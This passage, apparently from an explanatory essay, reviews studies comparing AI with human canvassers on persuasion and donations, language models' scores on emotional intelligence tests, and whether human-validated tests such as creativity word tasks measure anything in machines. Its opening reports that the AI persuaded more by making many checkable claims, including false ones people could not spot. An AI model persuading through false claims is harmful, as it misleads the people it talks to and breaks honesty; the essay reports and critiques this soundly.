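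The AI was more persuasive when it made more factual claims, whether or not they were true. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 when the researchers slowed it down. People mostly couldn't tell which claims were false. An employer would have to check accuracy separately from persuasiveness, since a canvasser who wins people over with false claims isn't doing the job well.

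### Donations, and what lasted

In the fourth experiment, people talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

The paper bases its claim that AI was more than three times as effective as the canvassers on this. The ratio is imprecise because the 95% interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence between AI and canvassers is better established, with an interval of 11.3 to 18.1. But it is again a difference in averages, and people were giving a small amount from money they had just received.

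Most of the effect on opinions faded. When the researchers recontacted participants from the first three experiments after 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

The persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to, so the experiments don't compare AI with someone like a doctor or friend, who may persuade through trust built over years.

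### Emotional intelligence tests

*Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) evaluated six models on five standard tests. In one item, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses whether Alfonso most likely feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. Other items are about how to help an upset colleague or control one's own irritation. Experts set the correct answers for one test, and the answers for the other four are based mainly on psychological theories of emotion and conflict.

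The models answered 81% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 56% for people in the studies that originally validated the tests. The human samples had 112 to 200 people each, mostly students. The researchers tested the models in December 2024 and January 2025, and newer models have since replaced them.

Schlegel and colleagues report averages and standard deviations, so readers can roughly estimate the models' rank among people if human scores follow a bell curve. They also gave the tests to new groups of 90 to 97 adults for another part of the study, which provides a second sample for comparison.

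| Test | Models' average | Percentile in the original sample | Percentile in the new sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managing emotions in everyday situations | 78% | Above 99 | 74 |
| Understanding emotions | 78% | 92 | 88 |
| Recognising mixed emotions | 85% | 84 | 89 |
| Controlling one's own emotions at work | 86% | Above 99 | Above 99 |
| Managing other people's emotions at work | 75% | 95 | 92 |

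The new groups took shorter and possibly easier versions of the first two tests, which could explain part of the drop from above 99 to 74. The models were still in or very near the top quartile on all five tests in both samples.

Memorised answers probably don't explain this. The items for three of the tests are available online, but copyright restricts the items for the two workplace tests. The models had their highest average on one of those two. Questions that people found hard also tended to be harder for the models, with a correlation of 0.46.

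### From a test item to a conversation

A test item describes the situation in a few sentences and includes the right answer among the options. In a conversation, a colleague may say "I'm fine" and mean the opposite. The listener has to notice, decide whether to ask, and remember what upset the colleague last month. The listener's reply changes what the colleague says next, so an early mistake can make the rest of the conversation harder. Schlegel and colleagues acknowledge that their tests leave out much of this ambiguity and background.

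*Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on identifying emotions and on responding to them during an interaction. Models that were excellent at identifying emotions often failed to respond with consistent empathy, which is a reason not to infer skill in conversation from a high test score.

But AI can do well in live conversations too. In the donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, people rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers. Those ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced. The conversations also lasted about ten minutes, while a manager or therapist has to get on with the same person for months.

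### What a human test measures in a machine

Psychologists check that a test is reliable (it gives consistent results) and valid (it measures what it is supposed to) for the kind of people who will take it. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that a test validated on one population may not be valid for another. Comparing two groups requires measurement invariance, which means that the same score represents the same level of ability in both.

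The objection is older than language models. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) describes a computer with separate programs for finding patterns in shapes, continuing number series and solving verbal analogies. The computer might get a respectable IQ score and still be nearly useless for anything else, which would be unlikely in a person with the same score.

This problem can be serious in the word test. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle, 2026) compared models with lists of nouns that a computer picked at random from a dictionary database, and no family of models scored higher than the random lists. The researchers measured the distance between words differently from the original test, but they note that Chen and Ding had also found that random words generally scored highest under the original method.

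Creativity usually requires both novelty and relevance, but a random list of words is new without having a purpose. Nakajima and colleagues therefore proposed a version of the test in which all ten words must also relate to a given word. For "unity", one model's list included "harmony", "separation" and "coalition". Smaller models often did best on this version, while more advanced ones chose words that were more relevant but less varied.

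Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found that models scored higher when asked for different words than when asked for any ten words. This shows that the models followed the instructions, but not that the score measures creativity in a machine. In the same study, GPT-4 beat the average person on the word test, but this advantage didn't carry over to writing. Human-written haikus and film synopses scored higher than GPT-4's on a computer measure of how widely their ideas ranged. The human texts came from a poetry website and a film database, so their writers may have been more skilled than average.

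One reply is that users do not care whether an AI works as a human would, as long as readers prefer its story or a charity receives more money. This is a good defence of the persuasion and writing studies, because they measured changes in opinion, donations and readers' choices. Those results do not depend on AI being persuasive or creative in the way humans are.

The reply is a weaker defense of the word test, because hardly anyone needs ten unrelated nouns. It applies partly to the emotion tests. Good written advice about an upset colleague is useful whatever produced it, so the scores support a claim about giving such advice. But calling a model "more emotionally intelligent than 90% of people" also suggests how it would behave with a real colleague, which researchers would have to test separately.
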